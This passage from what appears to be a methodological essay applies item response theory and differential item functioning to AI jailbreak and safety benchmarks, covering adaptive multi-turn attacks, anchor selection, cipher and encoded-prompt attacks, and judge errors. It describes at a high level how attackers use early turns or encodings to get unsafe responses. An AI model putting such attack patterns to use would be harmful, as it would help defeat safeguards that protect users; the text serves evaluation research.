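For example, an attacker might have three prompts of difficulty −1, 0 and 2, send them in that order and stop at the first unsafe response. Language models A and B have θ = 1 and θ = 0, respectively. The attacker reaches the hardest prompt 64% of the time against A and 37% of the time against B. The share of sent prompts that get an unsafe response is 33% for A and 46% for B. If both models had received all three prompts, the shares would have been 37% and 55%, so the adaptive attack makes A's advantage look smaller.

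An analyst who knew the three difficulties could still estimate θ correctly, as computerised adaptive tests do. For one such test, Li and colleagues first estimated item difficulties from the responses of thousands of language models. Their program then picked each item at random from the five most informative ones. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 items, the program needed only 41 per model. But an adaptive attacker often writes a new prompt in reply to the last response. If no other language model has received that prompt, the analyst cannot separate its difficulty from the robustness of the model that received it.

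In a multi-turn attack, the earlier conversation also affects the difficulty of each new prompt. Developers of adaptive tests assume that an item is equally hard whatever comes before it, an assumption that Wainer and colleagues say is rarely checked. They cite a study that placed 15 analogy questions in seven different tests and found significantly different difficulty estimates for nine of them. The test developers did not intend those differences, but an attacker deliberately uses the early turns to make later requests harder to refuse.

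*Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* analyzes a test of abstract puzzles with an autoregressive item response model, in which the chance of success also depends on earlier responses. A similar term could account for whether the language model's last response was safe. But it would miss much of the dependence, because the language model's next response depends on the full text of the conversation.

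A more practical approach is to treat the whole attack as one item. The evaluator fixes the attacker, the harmful goal and the maximum number of turns, and records only whether the attack succeeds. Every language model then faces the same procedure, although the prompts differ. Wainer and colleagues' definition of a testlet allows for a path that branches according to the test-taker's responses. The difficulty b includes the attacker's skill, so it will change if a human attacker improves with practice or if the evaluator replaces an automated attacker with a stronger one.

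Alternatively, evaluators can record the prompts from attacks on one language model and replay them to the others. This restores a common set of items, but the attacker adapted those prompts to the first model's weaknesses, so they will probably be harder for that model than for an equally robust one that the attacker did not target.

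## Differential item functioning: groups, tests and anchors

A prompt that an attacker has adapted to one language model is probably harder for that model than for others of equal robustness. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem at the group level, where a scenario is harder for one group of models, such as those from one developer, than for equally robust models in another group. If many scenarios have DIF, a θ of 1 no longer means the same thing in both groups, and comparisons between them become unreliable.

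### Equal robustness, unequal chances

A scenario is free of DIF if, at every level of robustness, the chance of a safe response is the same in every group:

P(safe | θ, group) = P(safe | θ).

Holding θ fixed separates DIF from a difference in average scores, which psychometricians call impact. Suppose that less robust models respond safely to a scenario 50% of the time and more robust models 90% of the time, whatever family they belong to. Family A has 10 of the less robust models and 30 of the more robust ones, and family B has 30 and 10. Family A will respond safely 80% of the time and family B 60%, a gap of 20 points without any DIF. Impact can also hide DIF. Two families may have the same attack success rate on a scenario because the scenario is easier for the less robust family than its θ implies.

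Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, distinguish uniform from non-uniform DIF. If each family has its own discrimination and difficulty for a scenario, the gap between their log-odds of a safe response at a given θ is

a_A(θ − b_A) − a_B(θ − b_B).

When the two discriminations are equal, θ cancels and the gap is a(b_B − b_A) at every level of robustness, which is called uniform DIF. When they differ, the gap changes with θ and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, let a = 1 and b = 0 for family A, and a = 2 and b = 1 for family B. At θ = 0, A's models respond safely 50% of the time and B's only 12%. At θ = 2, both respond safely 88% of the time, and above that B does slightly better. If no tested model has a θ above 2, the curves never cross within the data, but the DIF is still non-uniform.

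### Mantel-Haenszel, logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

The Mantel-Haenszel test does not require an item response model. The analyst sorts the language models into strata by total score and compares the families within each stratum. The table gives invented results for one scenario and 80 models.

| Stratum | Family A | Family B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 10 of 20 safe | 5 of 20 safe | (10 × 15) ÷ (10 × 5) = 3 |
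| High total score | 18 of 20 safe | 15 of 20 safe | (18 × 5) ÷ (2 × 15) = 3 |

To combine the strata, the analyst adds up the numerators and the denominators separately, after dividing each by the number of models in its stratum, here 40:

(150/40 + 90/40) ÷ (50/40 + 30/40) = 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

Among models with similar total scores, A's odds of a safe response are thus three times B's. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35, which gives −2.58. A negative value means the scenario favours the reference group, here A.

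*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes the ETS categories. DIF is negligible if its size on this scale is below 1 or does not differ significantly from zero. It is large if its size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise.

The example's DIF value of 2.58 is far above 1.5, but its standard error is about 1.28. The value is therefore barely significantly different from zero and not significantly greater than 1, so the DIF counts as intermediate under the ETS rules. A common version of the test, with a continuity correction, gives p = 0.08, which would make the DIF negligible. With twice as many models and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.91 and the DIF would count as large, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

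Because the Mantel-Haenszel test combines the strata, it can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose that the two families' results in the high stratum were swapped. The scenario would then favour A threefold among the less robust models and B threefold among the more robust ones. The common odds ratio would be only 1.29, or −0.59 on the ETS scale, which is negligible. Logistic regression can detect this pattern because it has a term for it:

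log-odds of a safe response = c₀ + c₁ × score + c₂ × group + c₃ × score × group.

The coefficient c₂ measures uniform DIF and c₃ measures non-uniform DIF. Let the score be 0 in the low stratum and 1 in the high stratum, and let the group be 1 for A and 0 for B. In the original table, c₂ is 1.10, the logarithm of 3, and c₃ is 0. After the swap, c₂ is still 1.10 but c₃ is −2.20.

Both methods match models on their total score instead of θ. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about θ, so the matching works as long as the other scenarios are free of DIF. Wallin and Huang note that this fails under the two-parameter model, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues preferred for all eight of their safety benchmarks. Coarse strata make the matching worse. If A's models in the low stratum were on average half a logit more robust than B's, that difference alone would explain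 nearly half of the apparent DIF there.

Lord's chi-square compares the item parameters directly. The analyst fits the two-parameter model separately in each family, puts the results on a common scale, and tests whether a scenario's discrimination and difficulty differ by more than their errors allow. For difficulty alone, the test statistic is

z = (b_A − b_B) ÷ √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The full version combines the differences in a and b into a chi-square with two degrees of freedom, so it can detect both kinds of DIF. It requires fitting every scenario's curve twice, and few safety studies have enough models for that. The choice of method also matters because different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same item, as *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns.

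### Groups of models and repeated conditions

DIF theory assumes that test-takers fall into separate groups. Model families meet this assumption because each language model belongs to only one, but family may still be the wrong way to divide them. In Zhang and colleagues' translation data, the configurations that were least safe in English included every Grok and DeepSeek configuration but only two of Claude's five. Wallin and Huang describe two alternatives. Tree-based methods search for combinations of recorded characteristics, which for language models might be developer, size and use of reasoning. Mixture models instead infer hidden groups from the responses. In one study they cite of human test-takers, the hidden groups corresponded only weakly to the characteristic a conventional analysis would have used.

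A perturbation is a condition under which evaluators retest the same models, not a group of test-takers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) make this point about translation in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* The "groups" in their data are language versions of a benchmark that the same models answered.

Researchers who test people usually need separate samples even to compare test conditions, because someone who has seen a question may remember it. In *A Different View on DIF* (2010), Bechger, Maris and Verstralen compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took part of an IQ test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. The 15 questions looked identical in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed significantly between the two. Evaluators can give the same language model both versions of a test and compare its responses.

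This makes matching unnecessary. Under the Rasch model, consider only the language models that respond safely to one version of a request and unsafely to the other. If the plain version has difficulty b and the perturbed version b′, then

P(only plain safe) ÷ P(only perturbed safe) = e^(b′ − b).

Robustness cancels, so the analyst does not have to estimate it. If 12 models are safe only on the plain version and 2 only on the perturbed one, the perturbation has added ln(12/2), or about 1.8 logits, of difficulty. A model's special strength on the underlying request also cancels if it helps equally with both versions. The comparison therefore avoids much of the dependence between versions of one request, but it does not remove a model's special weakness against the perturbation, which affects only the perturbed version.

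The standard errors also change. Lord's test adds the variances of the two estimates, which assumes they are independent. When the same models take both versions, the analyst also has to subtract twice the covariance of the estimates. If models that do unexpectedly well on the plain version tend to do so on the perturbed version, leaving out the covariance makes the standard error too large, and the test will miss real shifts.

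The equivalent of DIF is a request's departure from the perturbation's usual effect, which Zhang and colleagues call τ. A shift of 1.8 logits is not enough to establish such a departure, because the perturbation may make every request 1.8 logits harder. To find DIF in the original sense, the evaluator has to check whether the shift differs between families. If the split is 12 to 2 in family A and 6 to 6 in family B, the perturbation adds 1.8 logits in A and nothing in B. We can conclude this without assuming anything about how robust the families are, since each shift comes from within one family. But we cannot tell whether the perturbed version is unusually hard for A or the plain version is unusually easy for it.

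### Why the responses cannot identify the anchor

The same ambiguity affects every attempt to name the scenarios that have DIF. Suppose that an analyst fits the Rasch model to each family separately and gets difficulties of 0, 0 and 0 for three scenarios in family A, and 0, 1 and 1 in family B. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero. To compare the families, the analyst must assume that something is equal in both, usually the difficulty of one or more anchor items. If both families have an average θ of 0 on their own scales, the options include these:

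| What the analyst holds equal | B's difficulties on A's scale | Scenarios with DIF | B's average θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Scenarios 2 and 3 | −1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all three | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 2 and 3 | −0.67 |

All three rows predict exactly the same responses, so the data cannot be used to determine whether one, two or three scenarios have DIF, or whether B is as robust as A or up to a full logit less robust. Testing more models on the same scenarios would not answer either question.

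The example simplifies one by Bechger and colleagues, who imagined giving three arithmetic problems to pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. The first was 365 − 277, the second required knowing that multiplication comes before addition, and the third involved fractions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third problems was the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the first relative to the other two changed. An analyst who wants the largest consistent set would use the second and third as anchors. Content experts might choose the first, because it is the only one that pupils in both groups should find easy. In the illustration, half of the second group reached the pass mark under one choice and about 10% under the other.

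Many methods in effect assume that items with DIF are a minority. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, call this an opinion that evidence can neither confirm nor refute. They cite their colleague Norman Verhelst's remark that items may show DIF in a test where they are a minority but not in one where they are the majority. This could easily happen in adversarial benchmarks. If encoded scenarios are especially hard for one model family and make up 20% of the benchmark, they will show DIF. If they make up 80%, the plain scenarios will show DIF instead, and the family's estimated robustness will fall.

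Bechger and Maris propose testing pairs of items. The difference in difficulty between two scenarios does not depend on where the scale's zero is set, so an analyst can estimate it in each family and compare the results. In the example, scenario 2 is as hard as scenario 1 in family A and one logit harder in family B, so this pair functions differently in the two families. Scenarios 2 and 3 are as hard as each other in both families. The scenarios therefore fall into two clusters, within which relative difficulty is the same for both families. In the IQ test, Bechger and colleagues saw three substantial clusters.

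For comparing perturbations, clusters of items seem more useful than a list of items with DIF. If the encoded scenarios formed one cluster and the plain ones another, evaluators would know how much encoding changes the comparison between the families. They could report this change without first deciding which cluster measures robustness correctly.

### Purification, short anchors and robust scaling

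Evaluators who want a single θ for every model still have to choose an anchor. A common strategy is to test each item with all the others as the anchor. *Anchor Point Selection* points out that this assumes balanced DIF, meaning that the items favouring one group cancel out those favouring the other. When the assumption fails, the strategy produces many false alarms.

Suppose that four of ten scenarios are one logit harder for family B and the other six have no DIF. If we test each scenario against the average difficulty of the other nine, each clean scenario will look 0.44 logits easier for B, which is just over 1 on the ETS scale. Each affected scenario will look only 0.67 logits harder. Purification tries to correct this by removing the items with the most apparent DIF from the anchor, retesting, and repeating until the set stops changing. Here it would remove the four affected scenarios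 and recover the right scale.

Suppose now that six of the ten are affected. The clean scenarios will look 0.67 logits easier for B and the affected ones 0.44 logits harder, so purification will remove the clean ones and converge on an anchor in which every scenario has DIF. Wallin and Huang caution that convergence does not prove the anchors are clean, and *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that purification implicitly assumes a fairly large set of clean items.

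Julia Kopf, Achim Zeileis and Carolin Strobl compared strategies for choosing anchors in 2015 and proposed new ones. *Anchor Point Selection* describes one of their strategies, which runs preliminary DIF tests on every item, counts how many p-values exceed a threshold, and keeps four items as anchors. A short anchor is less likely to include an item with DIF, but it links the two scales less precisely.

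Peter Halpin's robust scaling, published in 2024, treats items with DIF as outliers. The analyst calculates each item's difference in difficulty between the groups, then estimates the shift between the two scales, giving outlying differences little weight. In the example with four affected scenarios, six differences are 0 and four are 1. Their average is 0.4, but a robust estimate would stay close to 0. Similarly, methods that minimize the total amount of DIF set the shift in the Rasch model to the median difference, which is 0 in this example. In the table of three scenarios, the median is 1, so they would identify scenario 1 as the item with DIF. None of these methods requires the analyst to name an anchor in advance, but all of them would still produce the wrong scale if most scenarios had the same DIF.

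### Anchors in the multilingual safety data

Zhang and colleagues needed anchors across ten languages. They first tried purification, but hardly any request behaved the same way in every language. When they considered only requests that drew safe responses between 5% and 95% of the time, purification left no anchors. Without that filter, the anchors it kept covered a very narrow range of difficulty. The estimates for whole languages (γ) and for individual requests (τ) then had a correlation of 0.94, so the equation could hardly separate them.

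They chose a less strict method. They kept the filter, calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, and averaged the nine values for each request. The 40 requests with the lowest averages became anchors. They held τ near zero for the anchors but did not fix it there, and used a looser horseshoe prior for the other requests. The correlation between γ and the average τ had a magnitude of 0.08 with the horseshoe prior and 0.19 with a normal prior. The lower correlation shows that the equation can separate the two terms, but not that it divides the effects between them correctly.

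The selection method is somewhat circular, because Lord's chi-square needs a common scale, which the anchors are meant to provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked it with methods that match on total score. Mantel-Haenszel worked badly. It gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of request and language, because some strata were empty or nearly empty, and it put almost all the rest in the ETS category for large DIF. Logistic regression worked better. It gave the anchors a median chi-square of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other requests that had passed the filter, but the median effect sizes were much closer, at 0.056 and 0.063. This is probably because a request can have a low chi-square either when it has little DIF or when its DIF is measured imprecisely, and choosing the lowest values selects for both.

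They also simulated data with the same dimensions as the real study, in which they knew which requests had DIF. They varied the share of requests with DIF and the direction of the DIF. In the realistic version, they drew the DIF from their own estimates of τ, of which 59% were positive. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors had DIF, averaged over 300 simulations per cell. If anchors were chosen at random, the share with DIF would be roughly the percentage in the first column.

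| Requests with DIF | Harder and easier in equal numbers | All harder | Realistic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When DIF was balanced, the method worked extremely well. When half of the requests were affected and all of those were harder, it did worse than random selection, as in the ten-scenario example. With the realistic mixture, it did better than random selection at every share of affected requests. This last result is fairly reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular, because the simulated DIF comes from estimates that already depend on the chosen anchors. The simulations also kept each request's discrimination the same across languages, so they do not test whether the method can handle non-uniform DIF.

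Zhang and colleagues also checked their results by refitting the equation with other reference languages. Two lists of the 100 highest τ values typically shared about 55 of the 145 entries that appeared on at least one of them, a mean overlap of 0.38. The rankings of language models were more stable, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88. An evaluator could therefore put more trust in the ranking of models than in the list of suspicious requests. However, all the refits used the same 40 anchors, which the researchers had selected for behaving similarly in English and the other languages. The check therefore does not show how much either result would change with new anchors for each reference language.

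### DIF in translated capability benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 looked for DIF in much larger collections of language models. Both used benchmarks of ordinary capability, and neither tested safety.

Dhar and colleagues studied translation with 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in seven languages. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted a Rasch model separately in each language and used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors to align each language with English. They then tested the remaining items for a change in difficulty, correcting for the large number of tests.

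On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF. The rates ranged across languages from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% on MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on both benchmarks, tied with Telugu on MGSM. These percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, the average for the whole MGSM benchmark would be about 36%.

The shifts were large as well as common. They averaged 1.14 logits on MGSM, or about 2.7 on the ETS scale. Maeda and Lu examined more than 42,000 items from American school tests and found that only 6% differed between boys and girls by at least 1 on that scale. The low rate is unsurprising because test developers wrote those items to avoid such differences, whereas translated benchmarks go through no comparable screening.

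The percentages from Dhar and colleagues are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The standard errors come from separate fits in each language and don't seem to account for the same models answering every version, which could make the test miss real shifts. But many open-weight models derive from one another, so the 102 models provide less independent evidence than the test assumes, which could make it flag too many shifts.

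The study's DIF test also conflicts with its conclusion that science and technology questions are the most stable under translation. Dhar and colleagues drew that conclusion because the order of difficulty changed least for these questions. But in MMLU the DIF test flagged 45.1% of them, the highest share of any subject area, and only 23.5% of humanities questions. Both results could hold if science questions vary more in difficulty before translation, since large shifts would then change their order less. An evaluator who checked only whether the hardest requests stayed the hardest under a perturbation could similarly miss substantial DIF.

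Their findings on discrimination matter more for safety studies. They could not test individual items for non-uniform DIF, because they found no set of items with stable discrimination to use as anchors. On MGSM, the rank correlation between items' discriminations in two different languages averaged only 0.10. Estimation error does not explain this, because when they split the models in half and fitted each half separately within one language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61. If harmful requests behave like mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues were wrong to assume that a request's discrimination is the same in all ten languages.

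### DIF between model families

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared groups in the strict sense, namely five families of open-weight models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). They used five benchmarks, each with results from 1,823 to 5,000 models, and asked whether the order of two models with nearly equal scores depends on items that favour particular families.

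They split the accounts that had uploaded the models in half. On the models from one half, they fitted a model with between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, without using the family labels, and measured how far each item still favoured some families over others. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. Then they rescored the models from the other half of the accounts, so that no model influenced the choice of items used to score it. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random selections with the same number of items and the same mix.

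The overall rankings hardly changed. However, when two models from different families had been within one percentage point of each other, their order often reversed:

| Benchmark | Reversals with low-DIF items | Reversals with random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

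On the first four benchmarks, low-DIF items reversed 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more of these near ties than random items did. On WinoGrande, they reversed no more than random items. The result held when Zheng and Yang left out each of the five families in turn.

Differences between families explain only part of the excess. Removing high-DIF items also reversed near ties between two models of the same family more often than removing random items did, by about 10 points on each of the four benchmarks. Removing high-DIF items therefore changes something else about the test, and this accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the excess. The excess also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability, and it fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points with a different method of fitting the dimensions.

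When Zheng and Yang estimated DIF separately in the two halves, the results correlated at between 0.31 and 0.59, and items with high DIF in one half tended to have it in the other, so the DIF was not just noise. Yet no family gained on every benchmark when Zheng and Yang switched to low-DIF items. They claim only that a lead of less than one point may depend on which items a benchmark contains, not that low-DIF items measure ability better.

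Differences of a point or less between attack success rates could be just as fragile. Evaluators could test this in the same way, but they would need far more language models than safety studies have used. Zheng and Yang ranked between 204 and 673 models per benchmark after removing near-duplicates from the same account and family, whereas Zhang and colleagues had 16 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192.

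## When a flagged perturbation is an artifact

A DIF test can show that a perturbation is harder for one model family than for another of equal robustness, but not why. In *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, Ackerman and Ma (2024) regard explaining the result as the real challenge, since software has made the tests routine. They end with four items from a standardised test and ask readers to work out which group each one favoured.

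### A second trait on which the groups differ

Around 1990 several psychometricians, including Terry Ackerman, Robin Shealy and William Stout, proposed that DIF needs two conditions. The item must depend on a skill other than the one the test is meant to measure, and groups with equal levels of the intended skill must differ in the other one. Ackerman and Ma give the example of a maths test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth-graders do not read that well yet, so their answers reflect both reading and maths. If the fifth-graders can all read the problems, their answers differ only because of maths.

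The two-trait equation for safety tests makes this precise. Suppose that two families have the same robustness, θ_R, but differ in their ability to read encoded text, θ_C. On an encoded scenario, the gap between their log-odds of a safe response is

a_C × (θ_C of family A − θ_C of family B),

where a_C is the scenario's discrimination for reading ability. The gap is zero if either factor is zero. If a_C = −1 and A is one unit better at reading the encoding, A's log-odds of a safe response are one logit lower than B's. That is 2.35 on the ETS scale, where large DIF starts at 1.5.

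A perturbation can therefore pass every DIF test and still measure the wrong thing. If two model families read an encoding equally well, they will show no DIF even if the scenarios mostly test reading. What a perturbation measures can also change over time. Once every tested model reads the encoding fluently, the remaining differences come from safeguards.

Ackerman and Ma represent each item as an arrow on a plane whose axes are the two traits. The arrow points toward the combination of traits that the item measures best. On most standardised tests the arrows fit within a sector 30 to 45 degrees wide, and items that point outside the sector for valid skills are worth checking for DIF. A plain scenario that depends only on robustness points along the robustness axis. An encoded scenario with a_R = 0.5 and a_C = −1 points 63 degrees away from that axis.

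The mixture of abilities being measured can also vary along the scale. Ackerman and Ma describe a 101-item graduate admissions test with three content areas and a single total score. Score differences below 35 reflected one ability, those between 35 and 80 reflected another, and those above 85 reflected the first again. A benchmark whose easy scenarios are in plain text and whose hard ones are encoded could have the same defect. θ would mostly measure refusal among weak models and handling of encoded text among strong ones.

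In 1996 Roussos and Stout distinguished benign DIF, which comes from a second skill that the test is meant to cover, from adverse DIF, which comes from one that it is not. Whether a flagged perturbation is an artifact therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose that family B responds safely to encoded requests because its models cannot read them. A company about to deploy one of these models wants to know how much harm attackers could do with it, so the inability to read counts as real protection for as long as it lasts. A developer comparing safety training methods wants to know how well the safeguards work, so for the developer the same result is an artifact.

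### Three systems that were safer under attack

The MLCommons benchmark shows how hard the causes can be to separate. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three had at most 31 billion parameters and five were larger. They applied twelve attacks to the 264 requests and dropped one from the analysis because their judge could not handle it properly. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of the eight systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

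One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to help generate the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for the others, so its gap may be overestimated. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between small and large systems as preliminary because they tested so few.

They suggest several explanations for the negative gaps. The systems may be genuinely robust, may have failed to understand the perturbed prompts, or may have recognised the attack and refused it for its form. The judge may also have failed to understand some responses. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

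Chance could also explain the result, because each system's baseline comes from only 264 responses, which gives a standard error of about two points at the average rate. The selection of requests may have contributed too, since every request had already drawn unsafe responses in its plain wording from at least two screening models. If some requests worked because of that exact wording, any rewriting would tend to weaken them. Consistent with this, sexual content had the highest baseline rate and was the only kind of harm with a negative gap (−2.64 points).

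The rates varied much less across kinds of harm under attack, from 14.78% to 22.66%, than they did for plain requests. Maple and colleagues argue that the attacks disguise the request, so refusals drop most for the harms that systems normally refuse most often. That is plausible, but a judge that reacted more to a response's format than to its content would also push all the rates toward a common value.

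### Failing to read the prompt

A system can give an unsafe response to an encoded request only if it reads the request and then complies. Let D be the chance that it reads the request and R the chance that it responds safely once it has done so. Then

P(safe) = 1 − D(1 − R).

The table applies this to three invented models.

| | Reads the request (D) | Safe once it has read it (R) | Safe overall |
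|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 20% | 96% |
| Middling model | 90% | 40% | 46% |
| Strong model | 99% | 95% | 95% |

The middling model has better safeguards than the weak one but does far worse. Maple and colleagues call this a capability threshold and say researchers have documented it repeatedly.

Item response models fit this pattern badly. A two-parameter curve with positive discrimination can only rise, so its best fit to these three models is nearly flat. If the test included only weak and middling models, robustness would appear to make failure more likely. The two-trait equation does better, but it adds the traits together, so poor safeguards can gradually offset poor reading. The product above is closer to how an encoded attack works, since the attack fails completely if either step fails.

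*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, reports success rates for 13 attacks on ten systems released between 2023 and 2025. Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate was 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59.2% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the requests were in cipher, the order reversed, with 42.5% against Claude and 9.5% against GPT-3.5. A capability threshold would produce this reversal, although only a test of comprehension could confirm that explanation. The same attack had a success rate of 0.5% against OpenAI's o1-mini, so a more capable system is not necessarily more vulnerable.

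In the MLCommons results, encodings drew unsafe responses 12% to 15% of the time, barely above the 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn that the rate may be low because systems failed to decode the requests, not because they refused them. But decoding failure is unlikely to explain most of the benchmark's results, since smaller systems should then have had smaller gaps, and they had larger ones. The gaps are averages over all eleven attacks, so decoding failure could still matter for encodings in particular.

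### Refusing the form of the attack

A developer can also train a system to recognise typical features of jailbreaks and refuse any prompt that has them. Maple and colleagues point out that such a system may refuse perturbed prompts even when their content is harmless, and may do better under attack than without it. They expect this kind of training to become more common and think it may reduce useful capabilities only slightly.

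Few people have an honest reason to append a string of optimised gibberish to a question, so a system that refuses such prompts blocks few legitimate requests. Refusing role-play or translation would block many more, because people ask for them all the time. Refusing a form also protects only against attacks that look like the ones in the training data, so a good result on a known template may not carry over to a new one.

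An evaluator can detect this behaviour by pairing a harmful request with a harmless twin, a request of similar topic and length that goes through the same perturbation. If a system refuses both, it is reacting to the form. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals of form and refusals of content separately in future work.

### Errors by the judge

Let α be the true share of unsafe responses. (In this formula α has nothing to do with discrimination.) The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is then

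E[rate] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose that 5% of the responses from each of two model families are unsafe and that the judge catches 90% of these unsafe responses. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe responses from the first family and 10% from the second, the measured rates will be 6.4% and 14%. The gap is 0.87 logits, or 2.0 on the ETS scale. If the judge makes these errors only on one perturbation, a DIF test will flag that perturbation even though the families are equally safe on it.

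A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still give them different unsafe rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the responses from each system are unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured unsafe rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more unsafe responses from the first system and flags more safe responses from the second.

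Real judges can err more often on some models than on others. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two judges often mistook a characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

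A judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Attacks that confuse a system with strings of gibberish may produce rambling, invented answers, which judges tend to label as harmful. Another group found that measured success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error caused this drop, because adding text to the end of a harmful response rarely makes it harmless. They recommend that evaluators report a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

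Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled responses. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would produce an attack success rate of 37.9% even if every response were safe, and the benchmark's rate was only 18.65%. Solving the formula for α gives −42%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the benchmark contains many more plain refusals, which are easy to label, than the human-labelled sample.

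The error rates that matter are therefore unknown, and modest changes in them could reproduce the main result. Suppose that the true share of unsafe responses was 10% both with and without the attacks, and that the judge caught 83.6% of them. The published rates of 11.08% and 18.65% would then follow if the judge also wrongly flagged 3.0% of safe responses to plain requests and 11.4% of safe responses to perturbed ones. There is no evidence that this happened, but Maple and colleagues say that responses to perturbed prompts are harder to judge.

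The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses. They agreed well on whether a response was unsafe (0.88), but less well on how far it legitimised the harm (0.54) or helped with it (0.63). One person labelled nearly all the remaining responses.

Maple and colleagues grade each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system, partly to offset errors the judge makes on every system. But division does not remove false positives, because they add to both rates. If a system is unsafe 8% of the time and the reference 2%, the true ratio is 4, which gets the lowest grade, "Poor". If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on both systems, the measured rates are 16.4% and 11.6%, and their ratio of 1.4 gets a "Good".

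An evaluator can also test whether a judge is consistent before using it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, make trivial changes to a judge's instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They then fit the graded response model, a form of the 2PL for ratings with several ordered levels, to check whether the judge measures quality equally well with each version of the instructions. They compare the judge with people only if it passes this check. Their judges rated summaries, conversations and images, but the same check would suit the MLCommons benchmark's 0-to-2 scores. A judge that passes could still be consistently wrong about role-play, so the comparison with people remains necessary.

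### Faulty requests and falling curves

The request itself may also be at fault. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, few of the ten "political activities" prompts clearly broke OpenAI's policy because many of them ask whether the system *can* do something, such as write campaign materials, and give no details of the campaign. A system that says yes and asks for more information has not yet done anything the policy forbids. The study that introduced these prompts nevertheless reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of a weakness.

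In an item response model, a faulty prompt of this kind can produce a curve that falls as θ rises. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use such curves to find wrong answer keys. They collected 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, mathematics or picking the better of several responses. For each item they fitted one curve on which the strongest models always match the answer key and another on which they never do. The second curve fitted better for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the other items. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels for this comparison by combining the judgments of several strong models.

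When the best models keep being marked wrong on a knowledge-test item, the natural explanation is an error in the answer key. In an adversarial test, the success rate can also fall as ability rises when the prompt and label are both correct, because an attack may work only on models above some capability threshold. A falling curve is therefore a good reason to read the prompt and some of the responses, but not enough to discard the scenario.

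### One perturbation worked through

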